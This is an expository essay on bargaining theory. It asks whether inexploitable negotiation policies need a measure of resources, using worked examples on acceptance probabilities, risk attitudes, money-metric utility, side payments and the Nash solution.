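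The author thinks this example is hard to express with utility functions because Ana is comparing several possible worlds. Ben considers $40 a fair share for himself in one, $60 in another, and $80 in a third. If notions of fairness are among a person's values, as the author believes, these Bens have different utility functions. To conclude that the demanding Bens do no better than the modest one, Ana needs a measure that applies to all of them, and the author uses the amount of money they take. A formal account of inexploitability would therefore need at least the concept of a resource.

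### Comparing people and comparing opponent types

The argument is easy to confuse with the more familiar one that two people's utility functions don't show which of them gained more. That problem makes it hard to choose a fair point. In a July 2026 discussion, *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum*, one commenter imagined Alice and Bob dividing some apples. Bob can dispute an equal split just by doubling the numbers in his utility function, or by saying that he is hungrier. The commenter concluded that a notion of fairness must come from outside game theory.

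Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, similarly argues that dividing gains equally makes sense only if the players share a currency, such as money or another resource, that has equal utility for both of them. Being able to count the apples does not meet this condition, because an apple might matter more to Bob.

Once Ana has settled on a fair point, she no longer has to compare her utility with Ben's, but she still has to compare opponent types, meaning the different utility functions that Ben might have. Each possible Ben's own preferences determine whether he would rather insist on his demand or accept her fair point, and multiplying his utilities by ten doesn't change the answer. But nobody's preferences determine whether one Ben ends up better off than another Ben would have, because each utility function has its own arbitrary scale.

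*Intertheoretic utility comparison* discusses a closely related problem, in which a single agent is uncertain about its own utility function. Comparisons between the candidate functions are therefore "intertheoretic" rather than interpersonal. If the agent weights the candidates by their probabilities, adding a constant to one of them doesn't change its choices, but multiplying one by a constant may change them. The issue also arises in bargaining theory, where the economist Andrés Salamanca describes an "inter-type compromise", in which a player who gets to dictate the outcome balances his actual goals against the goals of other types that people think he might be.

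### Dividing money with and without chance

How well dollars measure exploitation depends on what the possible Bens want and whether chance is involved. The easiest case has a single good, no randomness, and opponents who all want more of it. Suppose Ana and Ben can leave part of the $100 uncollected, and Ana makes sure that Ben never gets more than $40. Then no Ben who prefers more money can gain by insisting. The Bens may value each additional dollar very differently, but they all prefer $60 to $40 and $40 to $30. Ana relies only on this shared ranking, so any numbers in the same order would work as well as dollars.

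The follow-up's own proposal is more complicated, because Ben's $40 is an average. In the version above, he has a 40 percent chance of $60, a 40 percent chance of $40 and a 20 percent chance of nothing. If his utility is the square root of the money, this gamble is worth about the same to him as a guaranteed $32, and he would have done better to accept Ana's fair point. If his utility is the square of the money, the gamble is worth about the same as a guaranteed $46, so he gains by insisting even though he gets no more money on average.

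An ultimatum shows the same effect with simpler arithmetic. (This calculation is original to this report, not taken from the 2018 essay.) Ana considers $40 a fair share for Ben, he demands $60, and she can only accept or refuse. If getting nothing has utility 0 for Ben, she can accept with a probability of at most his utility for $40 divided by his utility for $60 without rewarding his demand. If she counts dollars instead, the limit is 40/60, or two thirds. The table compares this money rule with the utility-based limits for four types of Ben. The last column gives the guaranteed sum that each Ben would value as much as demanding $60 from an Ana who follows the money rule.

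| Ben's utility for x dollars | Highest acceptance probability that does not reward the demand | What the demand is worth to Ben under the money rule |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.67 | $40 |
| √x | 0.82 | $26.67 |
| x² | 0.44 | $48.99 |
| 1 if x is at least 60, otherwise 0 | 0 | More than any certain sum below $60 |

The money rule is stricter than necessary with the square-root Ben. If he sincerely insists, Ana averages $26.67 under the money rule, when she could have averaged almost $33 by accepting 82 percent of the time. For the Ben with squared utility, $60 is 2.25 times as good as $40, so he prefers a two-thirds chance of $60 to a certain $40. The last Ben has no use for $40. Ana can avoid rewarding him by always refusing, but she cannot make him prefer her fair point, because he loses nothing by insisting.

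Bernoulli's prisoner, who needs exactly 2,000 more ducats to buy his freedom, is an example of the last type. A commenter in the 2026 discussion considered a proposer dividing $10 who is so deep in debt that only $8 or more can save him, and thought he would be justified in demanding $8. Suppose the responder considers $5 each fair and follows the money rule. She accepts with a probability of 5/8, so the debtor averages $5, like everybody else. But he has a 62.5 percent chance of being saved, whereas the fair division would have given him none. He has therefore exploited her if exploitation is measured by what he wants, but not if it is measured in dollars. The responder could also decide that his debt entitles him to $8, but that would only change her fair point, and she would still need a way to enforce it.

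### Why the money rule deters risk-averse opponents

The money rule deters every opponent who wants more money and does not like risk. Let u be Ben's utility function for money, with u(0) = 0. Suppose u is increasing and concave, so each extra dollar adds some utility, but no more than the one before. Let F be the share Ana considers fair for Ben, and K his larger demand.

For a concave function, the utility of a weighted average of two sums is at least as high as the same weighted average of their utilities. The fair share F is a weighted average of K and 0, with weights F/K and 1 − F/K. Therefore

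u(F) ≥ (F/K) × u(K) + (1 − F/K) × u(0) = (F/K) × u(K).

The right-hand side is Ben's expected utility if he demands K and Ana accepts with probability F/K. It is no higher than his utility from the fair share, so he gains nothing by demanding K. If she accepts slightly less often, he does worse than he would with the fair share.

Setting u(0) to 0 loses no generality, because adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change the preferences it describes. The result also extends beyond ultimatums. By Jensen's inequality, if a utility function is concave, the expected utility of a gamble is never higher than the utility of its average payment. Ana can therefore randomize however she likes, including the way the 2018 follow-up suggests, as long as Ben receives no more than $40 on average.

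If Ben's utility equals his dollars, he also satisfies the conditions, since each extra dollar adds as much as the one before. For him the limit is exactly two thirds, so Ana would reward him if she accepted any more often. Two thirds is therefore the highest acceptance probability that works against every concave utility function. This gives Ana a reason to count dollars even if she cares only about Ben's incentives and doesn't think money measures how well off he is. She needs to know that he is risk-averse or risk-neutral, but not how risk-averse he is.

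For any opponent, the money rule prevents a gain from demanding K exactly when u(F)/F is at least as large as u(K)/K, meaning that the fair share gives Ben at least as much utility per dollar as the demand would. Concavity guarantees this, but some other utility functions satisfy it too. Suppose Ben needs $30 and has no use for anything beyond that. His utility jumps at $30, so it isn't concave, but he has no reason to gamble for $60 when a certain $40 covers his need. The rule would fail if he needed more than the $40 fair share but no more than the $60 he demands.

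Repetition also makes the rule safer. Suppose Ben has 100 separate negotiations of this kind, and his utility is the square of his total earnings. Under the money rule, insisting every time raises his expected utility by only half a percent, compared with 50 percent in a single negotiation. Ana could remove the incentive by lowering her acceptance probability from 66.7 to about 66.5 percent. Good and bad luck tend to cancel out over many deals, so an opponent who likes risk gains little by gambling. If Ben instead needed a total of $5,000, he would still prefer to insist, because the fair share brings him exactly $4,000, but his chance of success would be well under one in a thousand.

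If Ana wants to average over types, she needs a common unit. Suppose half the Bens she meets have square-root utility and half have squared utility. Under the money rule, insisting changes the expected utility of the square-root Bens by about −1.2 and that of the squared Bens by +800, so the average change is positive. But multiplying all the square-root utilities by 1,000 makes the average negative, even though it affects nobody's choices and doesn't change which Bens gain.

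One possible unit is dollars received for certain, as in the last column of the table. By this measure, each square-root Ben loses $13.33 by insisting, and each squared Ben gains $8.99. These figures account for each Ben's attitude to risk and can be averaged, though a dollar may not matter equally to both. But Ana can calculate them only if she knows the utility functions, and much of the appeal of counting money was that she didn't need to know them.

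### Several goods, and opponents with other motives

With more than one good, difficulties arise even when outcomes are certain. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing ten apples and ten pears, and Ana considers five of each a fair share. Ben asks for two apples and eight pears, which is still ten pieces of fruit. If a pear is worth three apples to him, and an apple counts as one unit, his utility rises from 20 to 26. If an apple is worth three pears, and a pear counts as one unit, it falls from 20 to 14. So we can't tell from the number of pieces whether he gains. The only changes that benefit every type of Ben are those that give him more of one fruit and no less of the other.

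If Ana prefers apples, Ben's request benefits her too, and she has no reason to object under Yudkowsky's criterion. She could price the fruit to get a single total, but Ben's gain in that total would depend on the prices.

An opponent may also want things that Ana doesn't count. One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal worried about "petty sadists", who attach a small negative value to the other side's gains. Suppose Ben's utility is his own dollars minus a tenth of Ana's. Her fair point gives him 40 − 6 = 34 units, and his demand would give him 60 − 4 = 56, so to keep him from gaining by the demand, she can accept it at most 34/56 of the time, or about 61 percent. If she accepts two thirds of the time, he gains utility by insisting, although he is neutral about risk and still averages $40. If he would pay 67 cents to take a dollar away from her, the limit falls to zero.

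In the extreme case, Ben wants only to make Ana lose. A refusal gives him what he wants, so no acceptance probability can deter him. After a refusal he leaves with no money, so counting his dollars shows no exploitation, even though Ana has lost the $60 she considered fair.

### Other ways to measure exploitation

Ana cannot tell from her own loss in a single negotiation whether a policy rewards Ben. She gets $40, which is $20 short of her fair share, whether Ben gets $40 or $60.

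Over many negotiations her losses do differ, because her policy influences how opponents behave. Suppose some partners sincerely insist on $60, and the rest are opportunists who insist only when that earns them more dollars on average. If Ana always accepts their demand, everybody insists and she averages $40. If she accepts slightly less than two thirds of the time, the opportunists offer her $60, while she averages about $26.67 from the sincere partners. The stricter policy earns her more if fewer than 60 percent of her partners are sincere. Ana can therefore choose a policy by looking only at her own money, but she has to predict how opponents will respond, which depends on their utility functions. If the opportunists had squared utility functions, they would keep insisting, and she would average about $26.67 from everyone.

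If Ana knew Ben's utility function, she could apply Yudkowsky's criterion without counting resources. But she would often have to rely on what Ben told her, and he has a reason to seem more risk-averse than he is. Suppose he cares only about average dollars but persuades her that he has the square-root utility function. She then accepts his demand 82 percent of the time, and he averages about $49 instead of $40. Dollars are easier to check because Ana can see in the contract how much Ben receives. But he could still hide a side payment he receives from someone else, so counting dollars protects her only against gains she can observe.

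In *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Samin (2024) advises an agent with partial information to give in rarely enough to be certain that it isn't encouraging the threat. Ana would list every type that Ben could be and accept no more often than the lowest limit on the list. If all the types are risk-averse or risk-neutral, she can accept two thirds of the time. If he might have a squared utility function, the limit drops to 44%, and her average payoff from a partner who sincerely insists drops from $26.67 to $17.78. If he might need exactly $60, she has to refuse every time. Because this certainty lowers her payoff when she cannot rule out unusual opponents, she may prefer to let a few of them profit.

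Another approach is to put all the types on a common scale by giving each one's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best outcome a utility of 1. The comparison then depends on which outcomes the scale covers. Suppose one Ben values money in proportion to the amount and gets $60, while another has the square-root utility function and gets $40. If the scale runs from $0 to $100, they score 0.60 and 0.63, so the Ben with less money appears to have done better. If it runs from $0 to $60, they score 1 and 0.82, and the order reverses, even though each Ben has the same utility function and the same amount of money as before.

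In *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, Hausman (1995) argues that the endpoints are not arbitrary. If utility measures only how far the world matches a person's preferences, two people at the bottom of their rankings must be equally badly off, because the world doesn't match either person's preferences at all. Two people at the top must likewise be equally well off. Hausman concludes that the scale from 0 to 1 is the only correct one for anyone whose utility has an upper and a lower limit. The scale has to cover everything the person has ever conceived of, not just the options in a particular decision.

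This would prevent Ana from choosing between $60 and $100 as the top of the scale, but it would make her measure depend on Ben's imagination. Hausman concedes that people who are good at imagining bliss would count as worse off. If Ben dreamed of owning a palace, he would score lower with $60 than if his hopes were modest, and his demand would look less exploitative. If Ben's utility keeps rising in proportion to his money, he has no top outcome, and the scale doesn't apply to him. Hausman uses such results to argue against the theory that a person's welfare consists in getting what they prefer, so the results give little support for using the scale in bargaining.

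Common scales also encourage people to distort their preferences. Demski (2020), in *Comparing utilities*, considers a group that adds its members' utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. Demski thinks the best strategy is to report 1 for every outcome above some threshold and 0 for everything else. Members who cannot lie have an incentive to change their actual preferences to be this extreme. Rescaling each utility function to have variance 1 discourages this exaggeration, and makes honest reporting the best strategy if everybody agrees on how likely the different outcomes are, but Demski notes that this is far from true in practice. The voting theorist Jameson Quinn warned Demski that the strategic voting this method encourages is particularly bad.

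Treutlein objects that maximizing the sum of such rescaled utilities can leave a player worse off than with no agreement. In one example, two players each get 0 if they pursue their own interests. Their utilities have the same variance over the four possible outcomes, so equalizing the variances doesn't change their relative scale. The outcome with the highest total gives one player −1 and the other 3. The player who gets −1 has no reason to take part, which is why Treutlein prefers solutions that select an outcome directly.

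A better scale for Ana's purposes assigns 0 to disagreement and 1 to the $40 that she considers fair for Ben. Ben then scores above 1 exactly when he gains by insisting, which is Yudkowsky's criterion in a different notation. (The scale is undefined for a Ben who finds $40 no better than nothing.) We can't conclude from the scores that a type scoring 1.5 gained more in any absolute sense than one scoring 1.2.

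### When inexploitability requires a resource

Ana can therefore define inexploitability without counting anything, as long as she names a fair outcome and knows which outcomes each type prefers to it. The fair outcome might be a treaty or a working arrangement that involves no transferable good. Garrabrant's definition in *Cooperative Oracles*, published a year before the follow-up, does not mention resources either. Its fair sets consist of the probabilities with which players choose their actions. The claim that one needs at least the concept of a resource is too strong if it is meant to cover every definition of inexploitability.

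But each of Garrabrant's players has one fixed utility function, and the follow-up is about worlds in which the opponent's utility function differs. For such worlds, game theorists can ask whether any type would prefer the treatment that another type gets. If Ana accepts the demands of square-root Bens 82 percent of the time, and those of Bens who care about average dollars only 67 percent of the time, the Bens who care about average dollars would prefer to be treated like square-root Bens. This comparison ranks both treatments by one Ben's preferences, so it requires no common scale. Ana can remove the incentive to pretend by treating both types alike and accepting no more than two thirds of the time. This gives her the money rule without assuming that a dollar is worth the same to everyone.

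To do this, she has to know which types are possible. If she knows only that Ben wants more money and doesn't like risk, counting dollars is a reliable substitute for knowing his utility function. This works because of what Ana knows about Ben's preferences, and the concept of a resource alone would not justify it. Counting dollars can fail if he likes risk, needs a particular sum, or enjoys her losses.

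The follow-up has a stronger argument if its conclusion is about money from the start. The claim that biased opponents do not take more money than modest ones requires a measure of money. Such a measure is compatible with expected utility theory, since one can record how many dollars Ben gets in each outcome alongside the utilities. But a table of utilities alone does not contain those amounts. In the 2026 discussion, one participant suspected that fairness depends on structural details of this kind, which game theory tends to leave out.

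Whether Ana should care about the money or about Ben's preferences depends on how her policy affects the partners she meets later. If they choose their demands based on their own preferences, she has to make insisting unattractive by their standards, and a Ben with squared utility will exploit the money rule. But suppose partners never change their demands, and those who earn more on average open more branches, each with the same bargaining habits. A Ben who averages $40 by insisting then grows no faster on average than one who accepts $40, even if he greatly prefers the gamble. Ana should then count dollars, because dollars determine how many demanding partners she will face.

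## Ways to measure resources when there is more than one good

If Ana and Ben divide fruit or land instead of money, Ana has to decide what to count. A good measure has to be countable and transferable, like money, and every type of Ben she considers must want more of it.

Many things meet only some of these conditions. A medical license is easy to count, but its holder cannot give it away. Ana can count peanuts and hand them over, but if Ben is allergic to them, a larger pile doesn't benefit him. If several goods meet all three conditions, Ana still needs a way to add them up.

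### Ten apples and ten oranges

Let the partners have ten apples and ten oranges, and let Ana consider five of each a fair share for Ben. He takes nine apples and one orange. Whether he has taken too much depends on the prices she uses:

| Price of an apple | Price of an orange | Value of Ben's fruit | Ben's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | $10 of $20 | 50% |
| $3 | $1 | $28 of $40 | 70% |
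| $1 | $3 | $12 of $40 | 30% |

The fruit is the same in each row, but Ben takes exactly half in the first, exploits Ana in the second and gives her a gift in the third.

Yet both partners may be nearly satisfied. Suppose Ben likes an apple as much as three oranges, and Ana likes an orange as much as three apples. If each counts the less preferred fruit as one unit, five of each fruit is worth 20 units to either of them. Ben has nine apples and one orange, and Ana has one apple and nine oranges, so each has fruit they value at 28 units. If Ana traded her apple for Ben's orange, each would have 30, and no division gives both of them more. Ana is well above her fair point, but at the prices in the second row, Ben has 70 percent of the value.

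Those prices matter to Ana if she can trade at them. If a market buys and sells apples at $3 and oranges at $1, she could turn her fair share into 20 oranges, but the fruit Ben left her into only 12. Without a market, she cannot exchange apples for oranges, and Ben's extra $8 worth of fruit is no use to her.

With a market, Ana also doesn't need to know Ben's preferences. Whichever fruit he likes, he prefers the bundle with the higher total price, because he can sell it and buy what he wants. He therefore cannot mislead her about his tastes, though he could still mislead her about the prices, or move them if the market is small.

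### Money-metric utility

If the partners cannot trade with anyone else, Ana has to take Ben's tastes into account. Economists often do this with money-metric utility, which *Who's afraid of aggregating money metrics?* (Bosmans, Decancq and Ooghe, 2018) defines as the smallest budget with which a person could be at least as well off as they are now, buying at fixed reference prices.

With both fruits priced at $1, Ben can get 28 units most cheaply by buying only apples. He needs 28/3 of them, which cost $9.33. The 20 units of the fair share would cost $6.67, so his demand gains him $2.67. Economists call this difference the equivalent variation when the reference prices are those from before a change. It is the amount of money that would have been as good for him as the change.

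If Ben had Ana's tastes, he would get only 12 units from nine apples and one orange. He could buy 12 units for $4, so he would lose $2.67 compared with the fair share. The fruit has the same market value for both types of Ben, but the money metric shows which type gains.

A related measure, the quantity metric, uses a number of identical baskets of goods instead of a budget. If a basket holds one apple and one orange, it is worth 4 units to either type. The apple lover's 28 units are then as good as seven baskets, and the fair share is five.

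| Measure | Apple lover's gain over the fair share | Orange lover's gain over the fair share |
|---|---|---|
| Market value, both fruits $1 | $0 | $0 |
| Market value, apples $3 and oranges $1 | $8 | $8 |
| Money metric, both fruits $1 | $2.67 | −$2.67 |
| Money metric, apples $3 and oranges $1 | $8 | −$2.67 |
| Baskets of one apple and one orange | 2 baskets | −2 baskets |

In the last three rows, the reference prices or basket affect how one Ben's gain compares with another's loss, but never whether a given Ben gains or loses. If Ana expects to meet equal numbers of both types, their average gain is zero at equal prices and $2.67 when apples cost $3. Bosmans and colleagues say such comparisons must rest on value judgments about the reference points.

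Capéau, Decoster and De Sadeleer (2019), in *Interpersonal comparisons by means of money metric utilities*, argue that an analyst should at least use the same reference prices for everyone, because using different prices for different people violates several principles of fair comparison. But using the same prices may not be enough. According to Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, a set of utility functions is comparable if adding some common unit always raises every one of them by the same amount. Everyone has to want the unit, and adding it to each of two options must never change which one a person prefers.

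Caradonna and Raines give an example with three households and two taxes that raise equal revenue. They compute each household's money metric at the same reference prices. The total loss is about 1.55 under the first tax and 1.31 under the second, so the second looks better. But these money metrics have no common unit, while their logarithms share one, a proportional increase in everything a household consumes. Measured in logarithms, the losses are about 0.65 and 0.88, so the first tax looks better. This measure counts a 1 percent loss equally for all three households, even though one has twice the income of the others. Some people would reject that judgment, and they could do so without disputing the mathematics.

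The basket of one apple and one orange is a common unit for the two fruit-loving Bens, but it isn't the only one. A basket of three apples and one orange is worth 10 units of utility to the apple lover and 6 to the orange lover. Measured in these baskets, the first gains 0.8 and the second loses 1.33, so the average gain falls from zero to about −0.27. Caradonna and Raines accept that a group may have several valid units and that choosing among them requires further economic or moral considerations. If people's preferences differ so much that no change would please them all, they have no common unit.

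Money metrics and baskets also depend on what Ben says about his tastes. Suppose Ana prefers apples too, so his demand would leave her with 12 units instead of 20, and she can only accept or refuse. If Ben cares about his average number of units, she can accept at most about 71 percent of the time (20/28) without rewarding the demand. Ana can tell from the demand that he prefers apples, but not how strongly. If he claims that an apple is worth only 1.1 oranges to him, the fair share appears to be worth 10.5 units and the demand 10.9. Her limit then rises to 96 percent, and he averages about 27 units by his true tastes instead of 20.

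### Debreu's coefficient of resource utilization

*The Coefficient of Resource Utilization* (Debreu, 1951) proposes a number to measure the waste, or "dead loss", across a whole economy when its arrangement is not Pareto-optimal. The coefficient is the smallest fraction of the available resources that could keep everyone as satisfied as they are now.

When Ben prefers apples and Ana prefers oranges, each has 28 units. The least fruit that could provide this is 9.33 apples for Ben and 9.33 oranges for Ana. That is 93.3 percent of the fruit, so the coefficient is 0.933 and the present division wastes 6.7 percent. Under the equal division, each has 20 units, which 6.67 apples for Ben and 6.67 oranges for Ana could provide. The coefficient is then 0.667, so the division that Ana called fair wastes a third of the fruit.

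Debreu's method requires no scale for anyone's utility and no outside prices, since the preferences and available goods imply prices. It does require knowing which bundles each person finds as good as their own, and a false report can change the result. If Ben claimed to share Ana's taste for oranges, rearranging the fruit would seem to gain nothing, and the coefficient would rise to 1.

But the coefficient cannot detect exploitation. If Ben took all 20 pieces of fruit, keeping him equally satisfied would require all 20, so the coefficient would again be 1. Ana could use it to see how much she and Ben lose by failing to trade, but not who gets the gains from trade.

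### Side payments and transferable utility

Adding money to the negotiation can make the goods easier to compare. In the online essay *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, Alice and Bob divide a pile of tokens that are worth far more to Bob. In an example from the comments, Alice can exchange all 100 tokens for $1, and Bob can exchange them for $1 billion. If they can divide only the tokens, Nash's solution gives them 50 each, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets $500 million. If Bob can pay Alice, he should take every token and give her a share of the money. If they split it equally, each gets $500 million.

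Nash's solution ignores the scale of each utility function, so the division of tokens cannot reflect how much more Bob can do with them, but a payment in dollars can. This is simple if both have quasilinear utility, meaning that each person's utility equals the dollars they have plus the dollar value they put on everything else. A payment of $1 then moves one unit of utility from Bob to Alice, so their utility is transferable. If both can also afford any payment they might need to make, Nash's solution maximizes the total dollar gain and splits it equally.

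Quasilinear utility is a strong assumption. *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games* (Görlach and Motz, 2024) points out that transferable utility requires a common currency with constant marginal utility, so that the thousandth dollar adds as much utility as the first. Ben does not meet this condition when he has square-root utility. Treating the gains as equal also assumes that a dollar matters as much to Alice as to Bob, which is Treutlein's condition for dividing gains equally.

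One commenter objected to the essay that utility is private and that nobody can compare it between people. The author replied that trade reveals valuations. If Alice accepts Bob's offer for a token, the token is worth less than the price to her and at least the price to him. A second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, gives bidders a reason to bid exactly what the item is worth to them.

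The auction shows how many dollars each bidder would pay, if they have enough money, but not how much each of them values a dollar. It also requires the payment to go to a third party. If Alice receives what Bob pays, she has a reason to bid more than the tokens are worth to her, because her bid sets the price if she loses.

Side payments give Ana a unit in which to state her fair point, but she still has to choose that point. Another commenter thought that an equal split placed no value on Bob's much better exchange rate. The author had imagined that Bob was simply lucky, and argued that the $1 billion depends equally on both partners' consent. If Bob had paid to acquire the ability, the author would reimburse those costs before splitting the rest.

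### Bargaining over goods instead of utilities

Nash's theory starts from the utilities that people get from the goods, rather than from the goods themselves. The economist John Roemer criticized this starting point because two quite different disputes can produce the same set of possible utilities. A theory that uses only utilities must treat those disputes alike, so it discards facts about the resources that may be relevant.

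*Competitive equilibrium as a bargaining solution* (Alon and Lehrer, 2016) illustrates the problem with two partners who are dividing an acre of land and get nothing if they fail to agree. Both want more land, and nothing else is known about their preferences. Each partner's utility could be the fraction x of the acre they receive, or it could be √x for the first partner and 1 − √(1 − x) for the second. In both cases, the utilities add up to 1 when the partners divide the whole acre, so the set of possible utility pairs is the same. The standard solutions give each partner a utility of one half. With the first pair of functions, each gets half an acre. With the second pair, the first partner gets a quarter of the acre and the second gets three quarters.

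The example is less damaging if the utilities describe real attitudes to risk. The second pair of functions then describes a cautious partner and one who enjoys gambling, who are different people from the first pair. The Institute for New Economic Thinking notes that Nash's solution gives less to the more risk-averse bargainer, all else being equal. Caution may not justify a smaller share, but the smaller share does reflect a real difference between the partners. Roemer's criticism is strongest when an arbitrator knows only how the partners rank the goods.

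Alon and Lehrer's own solution uses only the goods, each partner's ranking of them, and what each would have if talks failed. Each partner starts with that fallback plus an equal share of whatever is left. The partners then trade at prices that make demand for each good equal its supply. Alon and Lehrer derive this procedure from four conditions, most importantly that an impartial arbitrator could defend and carry out the result.

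In one example, two partners divide an acre of land, $1 million and two tons of wheat seed. The first cares more about land, and the second about money and seed. If neither has a fallback, the first gets two thirds of an acre, $400,000 and 0.8 tons of seed, and the second gets the rest. Neither prefers the other's bundle. If the second partner has a better fallback, the first partner's share falls to about 0.55 acres, $286,000 and 0.57 tons of seed.

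Alon and Lehrer's solution can also account for differences in ownership that utilities don't reflect. Suppose both partners have identical tastes and need some of every good to get any utility. If talks fail, one keeps all the land and seed but has no money, and the other has nothing. Both fallbacks have zero utility, so a theory based on utilities divides everything equally. Alon and Lehrer's solution gives the owner of the land and seed five sixths of each good.

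In the fruit example, with no fallbacks and opposite tastes, their method sets equal prices and gives Ben all the apples and Ana all the oranges. At these prices, Ben's original nine apples and one orange are worth exactly half the total. This gives Ana prices that suit the two of them, even if there is no market. But the prices come from reported preferences, so Ben can manipulate them. If he claims to like an orange as much as two apples, the price of an apple falls to half that of an orange. He ends up with all ten apples and 2.5 oranges, because the apples he actually wants have become cheaper. Alon and Lehrer point to existing games that could replace direct reports, since their Nash equilibria give the same allocations as competitive trade. When several sets of prices would balance supply and demand, the method's conditions also do not determine which set to use.

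Putting information about the goods back into the theory creates another problem. *Justice for the symbolically inclined*, a Times Higher Education review of a book by Roemer, reports his conclusion that no small set of appealing conditions will then single out one solution. For instance, a fair division may depend on whether a food is essential or merely pleasant, and people can reasonably disagree about how much this matters.

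People can also disagree about what counts as a resource. In Roemer's example, Andrea and Bob get different amounts of utility from corn because their endorphin levels differ. If endorphins count as a hidden resource, an equal division of resources has to compensate for that difference. Roemer uses the example to support a theorem that equalizing resources amounts to equalizing welfare. In *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1986) rejects one of the theorem's conditions, arguing that it makes sense only to someone who already thinks utility is all that matters. Someone who believes in equal resources needs a standard other than utility for judging whether one bundle is larger than another.

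Scanlon thinks that a list of resources has to be justified, and that it should contain things that serve interests people share despite their different tastes, such as food, shelter, education and the opportunity to practice a religion. Ana could choose what to count in the same way, by asking what Ben would have a use for under every plausible utility function. If she counted everything that affects Ben's utility, including his brain chemistry, she would in effect be measuring his utility.

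### Measuring bargaining power without a common currency

Görlach and Motz propose a measure that needs no list of resources. They consider three allied countries deciding how to respond to an attack. One is hawkish, one is dovish and one prefers a moderate response. If they agree on a moderate response, the third country may have dominated the talks, or the other two may have compromised. To find out, one can ask what the countries would have agreed on if the third had been hawkish or dovish. If the agreement would have been the same, the third country had little influence.

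In a game with two players, Ben's bargaining power is

(V − V′) / (B − A).

V is Ben's utility from the actual outcome, and V′ is his utility from the outcome that would occur if he had Ana's preferences. B is his utility from the outcome if both players had his preferences, and A is his utility if both had Ana's. Ben's actual utility function evaluates all four outcomes, so changing its scale has no effect. With more players, Görlach and Motz repeat the calculation with each other player's utility function and average the results.

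In the fruit example, suppose that either partner would get all the fruit if both wanted that partner to have it. If Ben had Ana's preferences, he would want her to have all the fruit and would end up with nothing. His power is therefore (28 − 0)/(40 − 0), or 70 percent. Ana's is also 70 percent, since she too has 28 of the 40 units she could have had. The two figures need not add up to 100 percent, and calculating them doesn't require fruit prices.

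The same feature is useful for cartels, whose members may be unable to pay one another without leaving evidence. Under Görlach and Motz's assumptions, a firm's power is its profit in the cartel divided by what it would earn as a monopolist. In their example, the most efficient of three firms could earn about 0.20 as a monopolist and the least efficient about 0.12. If both earned 0.06 in the cartel, the most efficient firm's power would be about 30 percent and the least efficient firm's about 50 percent.

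When utility is transferable, the measure equals a player's share of the surplus, provided that neither the actual outcome nor the hypothetical ones waste anything. Otherwise, the two can differ greatly. Görlach and Motz describe a game in which player 1 receives a whole cake 90 percent of the time. The rest of the time, player 2 proposes a division that gives player 1 nothing, and player 1 accepts. Player 1 gets 90 percent of the cake on average but has a bargaining power of zero, because the outcome would be the same whatever player 1 wanted.

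The measure could not replace a count of resources in a test for exploitation. By this definition, an opponent who profits from Ana's generosity without having to ask has no power, however much he takes. To calculate the measure, Ana would also have to predict several negotiations that never happen and know Ben's preferences, which he could misreport to distort the result.

It does suggest another way to compare Bens with different notions of fairness, as the 2018 argument does. Görlach and Motz change a player's preferences but still evaluate the outcomes with the original utility function, so they don't have to compare two scales. Their formula replaces Ben's preferences only with those of other players, and one of their conditions rules out considering anyone else's. But Ana could replace them with those of other possible Bens. She would ask whether a modest Ben would have done better,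 by his own standards, if he had bargained like a demanding one. If the modest Ben cares only about his average number of dollars, she can answer by comparing the average he gets in each case.

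## Theorems on opponents whose utility functions are misstated or selected

A modest Ben might start to bargain like a demanding one because he is lying about what he wants or because his wants have changed. If he is lying, his true utility function still determines whether lying benefits him, so there is no need to count dollars. If his wants have changed, or a different Ben has replaced him, no single utility function covers both the modest and the demanding Ben, so the 2018 argument for counting money applies.

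A company that hires a stubborn negotiator falls between these cases. The negotiator may sincerely hate to compromise, but the company chose him for its own purposes, and its preferences determine whether hiring him was worthwhile.

### Nash's solution and attitudes to risk

A lie about preferences matters only if the outcome depends on what people report. Most of the theorems assume that the two sides, or an arbitrator, apply Nash's bargaining solution to the reported utility functions. If u and v are the utilities of an agreement to the two sides, and a and b are their utilities if talks fail, the solution is the agreement with the largest value of

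(u − a) × (v − b).

Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions, which Kıbrıs (2008) sets out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. The outcome must be Pareto-optimal, and a symmetric problem must have a symmetric outcome. The agreement must not change when a utility function is rescaled or when options that the rule did not choose are removed.

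The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that disagreement gives (0, 0) and the outcome with the largest product gives (1, 1). No available outcome can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because combining a small chance of that outcome with a large chance of (1, 1) would give a product above 1. A bigger problem that contains every pair of utilities adding up to 2 or less is symmetric, so the rule must choose (1, 1) in it. The original problem is the same except that some unchosen options are missing, so the rule must choose (1, 1) there too.

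Suppose Ana and Ben divide $100. Ana's utility is the number of dollars she gets, and Ben's is the square root of the number he gets. If Ben gets y dollars, the product of their utilities is (100 − y)√y, which is largest when y is 33.33. Ana therefore gets two thirds of the money. At an equal split, one more dollar would raise her utility by 2 percent and his by 1 percent, so moving money to her increases the product. At $66.67 and $33.33, a dollar adds 1.5 percent to either utility, so moving money no longer increases the product. Kıbrıs gets the same proportions in an example about a country negotiating its tariffs with the European Union.

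If Ben claims that his utility is also his number of dollars, the reports are symmetric and he gets $50. The table shows the division for each pair of reports.

| | Ana reports dollars | Ana reports the square root |
|---|---|---|
| Ben reports dollars | $50 each | Ana $33.33, Ben $66.67 |
| Ben reports the square root | Ana $66.67, Ben $33.33 | $50 each |

Whatever Ana reports, Ben does better by reporting that his utility is linear in dollars. If she is honest, this lie raises his true utility from about 5.8 to 7.1 and gets him $16.67 more.

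Ben wanted to seem more risk-averse when Ana chose an acceptance probability based on his utility function, but under Nash's solution he wants to seem less risk-averse. Ana therefore cannot protect herself by always assuming that opponents exaggerate their risk aversion.

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that the square-root result holds more generally. If one bargainer becomes more risk-averse but ranks riskless outcomes as before, the other does better under Nash's solution. Their theorem covers two expected-utility maximizers who negotiate over riskless outcomes. It also holds for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the highest utility it could have got. That solution would give the square-root Ben about $38.

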